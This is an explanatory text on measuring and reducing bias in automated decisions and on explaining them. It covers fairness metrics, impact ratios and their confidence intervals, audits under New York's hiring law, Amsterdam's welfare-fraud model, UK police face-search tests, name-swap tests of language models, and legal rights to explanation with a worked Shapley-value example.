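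The true positive rate matters most to applicants whom the invented lender wrongly refuses. A debt charity might care more about the false positive rate, and a lender that sets interest rates from the score needs calibration so that it doesn't overcharge one group. Choosing one measure doesn't remove the other harms, so the lender should also publish the gaps between groups on the other measures.

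The third response is to question the base rates. The COMPAS data record arrests, and many offenders are never caught. Chouldechova cites FBI figures that the police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If the police catch offenders from one group more often, part of the difference between 51% and 39% comes from policing, and none of the measures in the table can separate that part from a real difference in offending. Even a real difference in repayment might result from past discrimination in pay. A lender's statistics would not show that, and whether the lender should make up for it is a moral question.

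### The four-fifths rule and small samples

The best-known pass mark for selection rates is the four-fifths rule, which treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US agencies adopted in 1978 for hiring tests. New York City's audits of hiring software also report impact ratios, though the city sets no pass mark.

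A ratio on its own can mislead when one group is small. Suppose the lender approved 800 of 1,000 applicants from A but had only 50 from B and approved 30. The ratio is again 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. An approximate 95% interval comes from the logarithm of the ratio:

ln(0.75) ± 1.96 × √((1 − 0.60)/30 + (1 − 0.80)/800)

Converted back from logarithms, the interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.94. The true ratio could be well below or well above 0.8, so the test is inconclusive. Two more approvals in B would have brought the measured ratio to exactly 0.80. If the lender had instead approved 600 of 1,000 applicants from B, the interval would run from 0.71 to just under 0.80, and the lender could conclude that the true ratio was below 0.8.

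With very large samples, a difference that is probably not due to luck may still be too small to matter. If a lender approved 8,000 of 10,000 applicants from one group and 7,800 of 10,000 from another, the impact ratio would be 0.975, with an interval from 0.96 to 0.99. The ratio also depends on whether the tester counts approvals or refusals. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 96% of another, the impact ratio for approvals is 0.98, although people in the second group are twice as likely to be refused.

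The rule's legal status in the United States is now in doubt. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of employment law. It said the guidelines had pressured employers into racial discrimination, because employers could be liable for unequal outcomes whatever their intent. By October, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Withdrawing them would not repeal the law on disparate impact, which private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce, as the National Law Review notes. Burrows (2026), a former head of the EEOC, defends that law in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* as one of the few existing ways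 to hold employers to account for automated hiring.

For lenders, a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 has already removed disparate impact from the federal regulation on equal access to credit. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* points out that courts may not agree with the rule. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that two civil society groups sued over it in October. Federal housing law still covers disparate impact in home loans, and some states' laws cover it more widely. An American lender of personal loans may therefore no longer have a federal duty to check its impact ratio, but the ratio is still just as informative about its model.

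### When the records are biased

Every measure except the selection rate relies on recorded outcomes, which may contain errors that favour one group. Suppose the lender's staff usually let late payers in A catch up, but recorded 100 similar people in B as defaulters. B has 700 repayers by the standard applied to A, but the record shows only 600.

If the model approved these 100 people at the same 15% rate as B's other recorded defaulters, it approved 15 and refused 85. Its true positive rate in B is then 555 out of 700, or 79%, instead of the 90% the lender measured. The test showed no gap between the groups, but the real gap is 11 points. More test data from the same records would not help. The lender would have to reopen a sample of files from both groups and apply one definition of default to all.

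The records also leave out everyone the lender refused. If the lender has been stricter with B, its data on B cover mainly the safest applicants. To learn more, the lender could approve a small random sample of applicants just below the threshold, though this would lead to some extra defaults.

### Why removing the protected trait is not enough

Deleting sex or ethnicity from a lender's data may not prevent discrimination, because other inputs can act as proxies that carry much of the same information. A postcode may be a strong proxy for ethnicity on its own, and many weak proxies can add up to a strong one. Suppose men's and women's averages on each of many independent inputs differ by only a fifth of a standard deviation. A model could predict a person's sex correctly 54% of the time from one such input, 84% of the time from 100, and 98% of the time from 400. *Classification* cites a study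 in which a model predicted sex very accurately from photographs of the retina.

Deleting a protected trait, such as sex, from a model's inputs can also make the model less fair. ProPublica found that about 48% of women whom COMPAS rated high risk were arrested again within two years, compared with 61% of men with the same rating. The rating therefore overstated women's risk relative to men's. Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

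To check for proxies, the lender can train a second model to predict the protected trait from the loan model's inputs. High accuracy shows that the inputs reveal the trait, but not that the loan model uses this information. The lender can then remove suspect inputs one at a time and compare how each removal affects the loan model's accuracy and the gap between groups. An input that widens the gap and adds almost nothing to accuracy is hard to justify. Income is harder to judge because it may be a proxy for sex, but a low income can also be a good reason to refuse a loan.

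### Overlapping groups

A model can treat men and women alike, and groups A and B alike, while treating some combinations of sex and group very differently. Each row below covers 250 invented applicants.

| | Approval rate |
|---|---|
| Men in A | 80% |
| Women in A | 60% |
| Men in B | 60% |
| Women in B | 80% |

The model approves 70% of men, 70% of women, 70% of group A and 70% of group B. The impact ratio is therefore 1 for each trait alone, but only 0.75 for women in A and for men in B.

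Testing every combination soon leads to small samples. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations, so 2,000 applicants would average 50 per combination. If the lender ran a separate test at the 5% level on each one, about two would look unfair by chance. The lender could choose a few combinations in advance, based on complaints or past discrimination, and treat any others that stand out as leads to check on fresh data.

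### When nobody knows who is in which group

Many organisations do not record ethnicity, religion or disability, so they cannot calculate any of the group measures for those traits. They can ask applicants, but people who fear discrimination may be less willing to answer.

Lenders can also guess applicants' groups from their names and addresses, but this tends to make gaps between groups look smaller. Suppose a lender approves 80% of group A and 60% of group B, so the true impact ratio is 0.75. The groups are the same size, and the lender guesses correctly for 80% of the people in each, with mistakes unrelated to its decisions. Of the applicants it labels A, 80% are A and 20% are B, so their approval rate is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 60% = 76%. The rate for those it labels B is 64%. The measured ratio is therefore 0.84, which passes the four-fifths test even though the true ratio fails it.

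European data protection law treats data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation as special categories, which organisations may process only on limited grounds. Sex and age are not special categories. The EU's AI Act originally let providers of high-risk systems use special category data to find and correct bias. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 extends this legal basis to providers and deployers of AI systems more generally. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* explains that the use must be strictly necessary for detecting or mitigating bias. The new Article 4a allows it only "on an exceptional basis", according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, so it does not give a lender general permission to collect its customers' ethnicity.

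European data protection authorities raised concerns about this use of sensitive data in January 2026, when the amendment was still a proposal. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from the campaign group EDRi, argues that the final text weakens or complicates the safeguards. A file that lists applicants' ethnicity can be used to discriminate as easily as to detect discrimination. The lender could reduce that risk by giving the file to a separate team or outside auditor who returns only group totals. But without any such data, neither the lender nor its critics could show whether the model treats ethnic groups differently.

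### Reweighting and adjusting thresholds

Developers can try to reduce a gap before, during or after training. One method used before training is reweighting, which makes some past loans count more than others. Each loan's weight is the expected number of loans with the same group and outcome, divided by the actual number. The expected number is how many there would be if repayment were unrelated to group. In the example, 1,400 of the 2,000 applicants would repay, so the expected numbers for each group of 1,000 are 700 repayers and 300 defaulters.

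| | Actual number | Number if unrelated to group | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, would repay | 800 | 700 | 0.875 |
| A, would default | 200 | 300 | 1.5 |
| B, would repay | 600 | 700 | 1.167 |
| B, would default | 400 | 300 | 0.75 |

In the weighted data, both groups repay 70% of the time, so group membership and its proxies are less useful for predicting repayment. The model may still use them, so the developers have to measure the gap again after training. If the original difference in repayment was real, reweighting also tends to make scores too low for A and too high for B. If the difference came from biased records, reweighting may bring the group totals closer to the truth, but it cannot identify the people whose records are wrong.

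Developers can also add a fairness condition to the training, which can preserve more accuracy than other methods but requires access to the data and the training software. A lender that rents its model has neither, and may only be able to change how it uses the scores.

Suppose the lender lowers the threshold for B from 0.70 to 0.60. This approves 40 more applicants, of whom 26 would repay and 14 would default. The approval rate in B rises to 64% and the impact ratio to exactly 0.80. The true positive rate in B rises from 90% to 94%, but precision falls from 90% to 88% and the false positive rate rises from 15% to 18.5%. If the lender breaks even on applicants with a score of 0.70, each default costs it as much as 2.33 repaid loans earn, so the 40 extra loans together lose about as much as seven repaid loans earn. The 14 new defaulters may also be worse off than if the lender had refused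 them.

The lender could reach the same ratio by raising A's threshold until it approved only 750 people in A. That would help nobody in B, and if 36 of the 50 people newly refused would have repaid, it would add 36 wrong refusals. A reader given only the impact ratio could not tell these two changes apart.

*Classification* applies several such policies to Federal Reserve data on the 2003 credit scores of 174,047 Americans. It assumes that a default costs six times what a repaid loan earns. A single threshold for everyone was more profitable than equal error rates, which were more profitable than equal approval rates. When thresholds maximised profit, the true positive rate for Asian borrowers was twice that for Black borrowers. Equal approval rates removed the difference in access, but made the false positive rate for Black borrowers more than three times that for Asian borrowers. The comparison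 kept the existing scores, so a lender that retrained its model with fairness in mind might lose less profit.

If the model ranks applicants in A better than those in B, there may be no threshold for A that matches both B's true positive rate and its false positive rate. To equalise both rates, the lender would then have to make some of A's decisions at random, deliberately making worse decisions about A without improving any about B. Collecting better data on B would be slower, but it could narrow the gap by reducing mistakes about B.

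Separate thresholds also treat similar applicants differently. An applicant from B with a score of 0.65 would get a loan, while an applicant from A with the same score would be refused solely because of their group. In many places that could be unlawful disparate treatment, even if the lender aimed to reduce disparate impact. To avoid this, a lender can look for changes that apply to everyone, such as counting rent payments in repayment history, and test whether they narrow the gap.

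## What bias audits and trials have found

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers to measure one kind of gap between groups every year if they use automated tools to screen job candidates or assess employees for promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), these employers must hire an independent auditor for this audit, post a summary of the results on their websites and tell candidates that the tool will assess them.

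The auditor calculates impact ratios for groups defined by sex, race and ethnicity. The ratio compares selection rates if the tool accepts or rejects candidates, and scoring rates if it gives scores. A group's scoring rate is the share of its members who score above the median for all candidates.

A scoring rate can miss the gap that matters most to applicants, which is the difference in who gets an interview. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and 500 of each score above the median. Their scoring rates are equal, so the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 80 of them are men, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview.

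The audit also does not measure accuracy. A tool that scored candidates at random would have an impact ratio close to 1 in a large sample. Nor does the auditor compare candidates by age or disability. The employer's notice must tell candidates that they can ask for another selection process or a reasonable accommodation. But a candidate with a speech impairment may not know that a video-interview tool scores such candidates badly, and the audit's figures would not show it.

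### Who complies with the New York law

Researchers at Cornell University checked 391 companies and found published audits from 18, according to NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024). That is about 5%, but not a compliance rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many had to publish an audit.

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it exclusively, gives its output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other factors. An employer that gives the score and the interview equal weight therefore has no duty to audit, and outsiders cannot easily check the weighting. Other employers may have nothing to audit, since Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some had avoided the tools because of the law.

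In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential issues. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller blamed the department for not using its own enforcement workbook or consulting the city's technology office.

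The gap between one and 17 is strong evidence that the city's reviews were superficial, but weaker evidence about the employers, since the 17 are potential issues, not proven violations, and one company may account for several. The Comptroller also examined the department, not the hiring tools, so the count does not measure how many tools disadvantaged anyone.

The department had relied on complaints to find offenders. But 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the department, so a lack of complaints did not show that candidates were content. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and watching demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also requires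 a study of how automated tools affect employees.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam went further than New York requires by measuring errors as well as selection rates for Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. The city had reason to be careful after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm played a leading role and officials falsely accused tens of thousands of families of fraud (Lighthouse Reports, *The Limits of Ethical AI*). Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer applicants, reject a higher share of those it did investigate, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

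Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the Smart Check model and an outside analysis of its results. Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a visible contribution from each input. It used 15 inputs, none of which stated an applicant's sex or ethnic background. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit their home. A "positive" is therefore bad for the applicant, as it is with COMPAS.

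The original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants show why the choice of measure mattered.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among applicants not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Dutch applicants fare better in the first three rows and non-Dutch applicants in the last. The percentages imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants in these data and 60% of the others were worth investigating, so the measures could not all agree. That difference may partly reflect labelling errors, because the labels came from past investigations and the city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation.

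Amsterdam chose to equalise the measure in the second row, reasoning that a needless investigation harms people and that every group should bear an equal share of that burden. But this measure also makes the gap look smaller. By this measure, non-Dutch applicants were 29% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, but they were 70% more likely when only people who had done nothing to justify an investigation were counted.

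The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. The developers reweighted the training data by nationality, which nearly closed that gap. But it also substantially increased the difference in how often a flag was wrong, as well as the difference in false positive rates between full-time parents and people without children.

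From June to August 2023 the reweighted model screened every incoming application. This time it was Dutch applicants who were more likely to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. The model also led to more investigations than the caseworkers' old method, but those investigations were barely more likely to find a problem. The city ended the project.

### Why did the gaps reverse?

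Chance is one possible explanation. Lighthouse's text gives the 22% figure but not the number of people it is based on. Suppose the pilot had covered 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and the model had wrongly flagged 122 women and 100 men. The ratio would be 1.22, but its 95% confidence interval would run from 0.95 to 1.57, so there might be no real difference. With 5,000 of each and the same rates, the interval would be 1.09 to 1.36, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. The city also compared many groups, which makes it more likely that at least one gap arose by chance.

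The threshold explains some of the pilot's poor performance. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. If 7% was close to the true share, and only the base rate differed between the two sets, an applicant with a score of 0.56 would have had about a 9% chance of being worth investigating. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was probably too low and that the city could easily have raised it. A low threshold leads to too many flags overall, but it does not explain why the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants changed direction.

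A distribution shift could explain that, since the people who applied in summer 2023 may have differed from the 2021 applicants. The way investigators labelled cases could also explain it. The caseworkers' old method had also wrongly selected more women than men, and apparently fewer non-Dutch than Dutch applicants, as the pilot did. This would happen if investigators confirmed suspicions more readily about men or about non-Dutch applicants, because fewer of the flags in those groups would then count as mistakes. The published percentages are not enough to distinguish this from a real change in the model's errors.

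The pilot's design made the question harder to settle because the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. The city could have sent a random share of applications through the old process, or had two investigators independently label a sample without knowing which applications the model had flagged.

Data protection law kept the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse wrote tests for city officials to run on the real data. The officials returned only totals, which let Lighthouse check the system without seeing anyone's file, but it had to trust their figures. When the city repeated parts of its own analysis, it could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some results changed by more than rounding would explain. Lighthouse found no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

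### Searching for faces in police photographs

In Amsterdam, investigators' judgements served as the correct answers. The UK's National Physical Laboratory had more reliable answers when it tested face-search software, because it knew who was in every test photograph. British police use the software to compare a picture of an unknown person, often from CCTV, with custody photographs. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports about 25,000 searches a month and about 19 million custody photographs.

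The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly from acting agencies, and a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers from six groups. The database held another photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches and none in 3,914, so any match in the latter was false. The software gives each possible match a similarity score, and users can set the minimum score for a match to be returned.

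| Threshold | Right person found | False match: white women | White men | Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 3.2% | 1.6% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 20.9% | 15.8% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 48.0% | 38.6% |

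At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women who were not in the database produced a false match 9.9% of the time, with a standard error of 2.6 percentage points and a 95% interval of about 5% to 15%. The interval is wider than expected for that number of searches, probably because the test used several photographs of each of only 60 Black women, and the software tends to make the same mistake with each photograph of one person. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 5.5% for all Black volunteers, so combining men and women would have hidden part of the problem.

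Journalists reported that false matches were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women at some settings. This ratio is much less certain than the difference between the two rates. The estimate for white women, 0.1%, has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, which suggests that it is based on a single false match, and one more would have halved the ratio. At a setting of 0.70, the ratio is only about 5, but the difference is 57 percentage points rather than 10, so that setting wrongly implicates far more people.

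At the highest threshold, 0.90, the software made no false matches in the test, but it found the right person in 99% of searches for Asian men and only 83% of searches for Black men. If the 3,914 searches had been independent, the true false-match rate could still be as high as 0.08%, or about 19 false matches in 25,000 searches for people who are not in the database.

### From the test to police work

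The person at risk from a false match is usually someone in the custody database who looks like the person in the CCTV picture and may become a suspect. Who is at risk depends on whom the police search for as well as on the software. The National Physical Laboratory recalculated its results as if police searched for each demographic group in proportion to its arrests, with a threshold of 0.70. Black women would make up 9% of the top false matches but only about 1% of the arrests used in the calculation. White men would make up 29% of those matches, compared with 69% of arrests.

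These figures come from a database with equal numbers from each group. The real database is about 100 times larger and presumably contains far more white men than Black women. Most false matches are of the same sex and ethnicity as the person searched for, so having more white men in the database makes a false match more likely when the police search for a white man. In daily use, the gap between groups could therefore be smaller than in the test, and false matches more common overall. The volunteers' photographs were also mostly clear, unlike many CCTV images.

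Police leaders knew of the problem more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the results in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, which cut the share of searches returning a possible match from 56% to 14%. The chiefs reversed the decision the following month after forces complained that they were losing leads. Home Office ministers first heard about the bias in October 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police*, and the department published the results in December 2025.

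Some of the leads lost in the drop from 56% to 14% would have been false matches, which the change was meant to remove. To find out how many were correct, the police would need to follow up a sample of the possible matches that the higher threshold removed and count how many identified the right person.

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to say which threshold they were using, but the Home Office says that at the police's threshold the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's test, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower reached that rate, and those are also the thresholds with large gaps between groups.

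The department's main defence is that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every possible match. The laboratory did not test those checks. Police inspectors have since examined them, and Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) relays the Guardian's account of their findings. Some investigators did not know that a match is only a lead and needs further enquiries before they act on it. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they acted inappropriately. Users also searched with pictures that were blurred or contained several faces.

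By November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but Wilding and Boffey note that nobody knows how many people officers questioned after a false match. People the police question and release may never learn that software suggested their names. The association of elected police commissioners, the APCC, said it seemed clear that the police had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards in place".

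The results apply to version 5.5 of Cognitec's software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the current version is 5.9 and quotes the company as saying updates have significantly reduced bias. The Home Office has bought replacement software from Idemia. In the laboratory's test, this software found the right person every time and made no false matches in any group over a range of thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. If that result holds for poor-quality pictures and a much larger database, police could avoid most of the trade-off between finding suspects and protecting people who resemble them. In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) also announced government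 plans for an independent watchdog.

### Changing only the name

Both Amsterdam and the laboratory compared different people, so something other than the model could explain part of a gap. Paired tests avoid this by changing only a name or trait. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) did this for hiring, lending and medical triage. It used invented profiles with no demographic information and tried each under six names, which suggested a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. Four language models made 7,909 decisions about these profiles.

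The researchers instructed the models to decide directly, reason step by step first, imagine a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, or decide after a chance to request more information. They also lengthened the direct instruction to match the step-by-step one, without asking for reasoning, to separate the effect of reasoning from that of a longer prompt. Each decision came from a single response without tools, so the test covers the kinds of decision that agents make but not the errors that could build up over a long series of actions.

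The models' answers vary from run to run, so the researchers needed to know how much of any gap between names was noise. An earlier draft compared the spread between the highest and lowest of the six names' scores with the difference between two runs of the same profile. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which the researchers took as a substantial disparity. Most of this apparent disparity came from comparing six numbers with two. If scores vary at random along a bell curve with standard deviation σ, two of them differ by 1.13σ on average, but the highest and lowest of six differ by 2.53σ. Chance alone would therefore give a ratio of about 2.25, even if names made no difference. The observed ratio was only about 7% higher.

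The published study corrects for this and adds a second test, which shuffles the name labels to see whether the real labels produce a more consistent pattern than random ones. In two combinations of model and setting, the spread exceeded the corrected noise level, but no group did consistently better or worse. In four hiring combinations, the overall spread was within the noise, but the groups differed consistently, and names suggesting white men got the lowest scores.

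The consistent effect was small, between 0.16 and 0.31 of the run-to-run standard deviation. That would make almost no difference to a strong or very weak candidate, but a rise of 0.31 standard deviations would increase a borderline candidate's chance of passing from 50% to 62%. If an employer screens thousands of similar candidates, this small shift in scores could therefore produce a noticeable gap in interview rates.

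These results do not show that language models generally disfavour white men. Three of the four models came from one company. Morla and colleagues also cite Haim and colleagues, who found that names associated with Black women drew the least favourable advice, and An and colleagues, who found gaps in varying directions across about 361,000 CVs. Names also suggest social class, and a paired test cannot separate a model's response to class from its response to race. The use of invented profiles may also have affected the results. Karvonen and Marks found that telling a model to avoid bias reduced hiring gaps in simple cases, but not when they added realistic detail.

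### Which gaps do people think matter?

Most bias tests look at important decisions such as hiring. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, looked at everyday ones, because people increasingly let agents book appointments and shop for them. They took activities from an American survey of how people spend their days and, for each one, had GPT-5.4 write a situation with two reasonable options, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. The model then chose between the options as 20 invented people from each of several groups, defined by race, gender or political views.

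The researchers collected 506 cases in which the groups' choices differed significantly. Agents playing Native Americans and Pacific Islanders chose formal channels, such as an online booking system, 40% of the time, compared with 57% for white, Black and Asian characters. Only a quarter of the "very conservative" characters completed the census online, while everyone in the other political groups did. In almost half the cases, all 20 members of at least one group made the same choice, which is much more uniform than real groups of people would be.

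The 506 cases do not show how common such gaps are. The researchers began with 804 combinations of activity and trait, and when one produced no significant gap, the model could rewrite the situation up to three times. If the four attempts were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 19% of combinations, or roughly 150 of the 804, would produce a "significant" gap by luck, although a preliminary screening step would have reduced that number. Luck is unlikely to explain most of the 506 cases, because Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max put the groups in the same order in about 93% of the 306 cases that the researchers repeated.

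That repetition used the same invented people, so if GPT-5.4 had given one group's characters more traditional backgrounds, all three models might have been responding to those details rather than to the group label. The test also told the agents whom they were playing, whereas a real assistant would have to know or guess its user's background. The test is therefore better evidence about simulations of the public than about how personal assistants treat their users.

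The researchers then asked 500 American adults to choose which of two cases should be reviewed for bias first. Across 8,010 comparisons, people prioritized cases with high stakes and cases in which every member of a group had made the same choice. The size of the gap between groups had a modest effect for political views and almost none for race or gender. An auditor who ranked cases by impact ratio would therefore review different cases first.

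Participants shown the same pair of cases picked the same one only 52.9% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Their combined choices showed clearer preferences. Of the 306 cases compared, 70 ranked significantly higher or lower than average, while random choices would have produced about 17.

Participants' explanations showed why their ranking is a poor guide to harm. Many treated the agents' choices as facts about real groups, and some dismissed gaps that matched their stereotypes. For example, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women look frightened, while another thought it was what a woman would do. In another scenario, all 20 non-binary characters made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one. Participants ranked this 276th out of 306, and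 one explained that the choice "actually seems believable". Alexander and colleagues recommend recording disagreements between participants alongside the ranking, and including people from the groups that the agents portray.

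## Explaining a model's decisions and checking the explanations

An explanation is good enough if its reader can use it for their purpose, and the people who deal with the hypothetical loan model have different purposes. The validator, who challenges the model before the lender relies on it, needs to know how it behaves across all applications. A loan officer who hears an appeal must decide whether one refusal was a mistake. The refused applicant wants to know whether the lender used the right information and what would have changed the decision.

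"Sufficiently explainable" therefore needs a separate claim for each reader, with a number that can be tested. The lender might require that validators who have studied the explanations correctly predict the model's decision on 90% of new applications. It might require loan officers to find the wrong income in eight out of ten files where testers have planted one. The law sets a minimum for explanations to applicants.

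### What the law requires

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer went to court to find out how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its result. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of its judgment in case C-203/22, the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

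The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal matter as well as a technical one, so a clear letter that misdescribed the model would not meet the test. A company can't refuse to explain a decision simply by citing trade secrets. It must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

This right comes from EU data protection law and covers automated decisions. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A credit agency therefore cannot avoid the duty by pointing out that the lender was the one who refused the contract.

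The EU's AI Act adds a second right. Under *Article 86* (AI Act Service Desk), people significantly affected by a decision can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, so it can apply even when a loan officer has the final say. It applies only where no other EU law provides the same right.

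It is unclear whether a loan applicant can use Article 86 yet. In the amended text from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), the article has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027. A private lender's model that is already in service by then will fall under the Act's high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly.

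American lenders must tell a refused applicant the specific main reasons, or that the applicant has a right to ask for them. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* notes that "failed to achieve a qualifying score" is not a sufficient reason under Regulation B, which implements the federal law on equal access to credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors that the lender actually scored. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A letter may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the applicant had moved in too recently, though such a letter would probably fail the court's test in Europe.

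The CFPB used to give more detailed guidance on AI. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) told lenders that they had to give specific reasons for refusing credit even if their algorithm was too complex for them to identify any. A second circular (CFPB, 2023) told them not to pick a reason from the agency's sample form if it did not accurately describe why they had refused someone. The agency withdrew both in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, because it now wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies (Federal Register, 2025).

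The withdrawal did not change the regulation itself. The rule that removed disparate impact in July 2026 apparently kept the duty to give reasons, since Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* does not include that duty among the three main changes it lists. Some states are adding their own duties. From January 2027, for example, banks in Colorado will have to show refused customers the data that AI used (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*).

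### Models that people can read

Some models need no separate explanation. A scorecard adds up points for each input, a rule list checks a few conditions in order, and a small decision tree sorts cases through a short series of questions. Amsterdam's Smart Check was a more flexible model that people could still read. With any of these, the calculation itself is the explanation, so it is faithful as long as the lender shows the calculation it really uses.

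Even then, the lender has to choose which parts of the calculation count as the main reasons. Suppose the lender replaced its model with a scorecard and refused an applicant who scored 68 points when approval required 84.

| | Applicant | Average of applicants who only just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 34 | 4 | 46 | 16 |
| Debts | 18 | 30 | 12 | 32 | 14 |
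| Repayment history | 20 | 21 | 1 | 27 | 7 |

The CFPB's commentary allows lenders to choose reasons using either comparison. This applicant's biggest problem is debt when compared with people who only just passed, but income when compared with all applicants. If the lender gave only the top reason, the applicant could therefore spend a year paying off debts or looking for a better-paid job, depending on which average the lender had picked.

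### Dividing a score between inputs

In a scorecard, income earns the same points whatever the applicant owes. In a more complex model, the effect of income may depend on debt, so there are no separate points to read off. Feature attribution methods divide the score between the inputs anyway. One of the most widely used, SHAP, relies on the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of how to share a team's winnings among its members. The value for input j is

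φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, where |S| is the number of inputs in S and p is the total number of inputs. v(S) is the model's average score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have values from a comparison group. If someone fills in the applicant's values one at a time in random order, the first bracket is the probability that exactly the inputs in S come before j. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in score from filling in j, over all orders.

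Suppose a model scores an applicant using only income and debt. Its average score is 0.50 with neither value filled in, 0.70 with income alone, 0.40 with debt alone and 0.45 with both.

| Order | Effect of income | Effect of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.70 − 0.50 = +0.20 | 0.45 − 0.70 = −0.25 |
| Debt first | 0.45 − 0.40 = +0.05 | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +0.125 | −0.175 |

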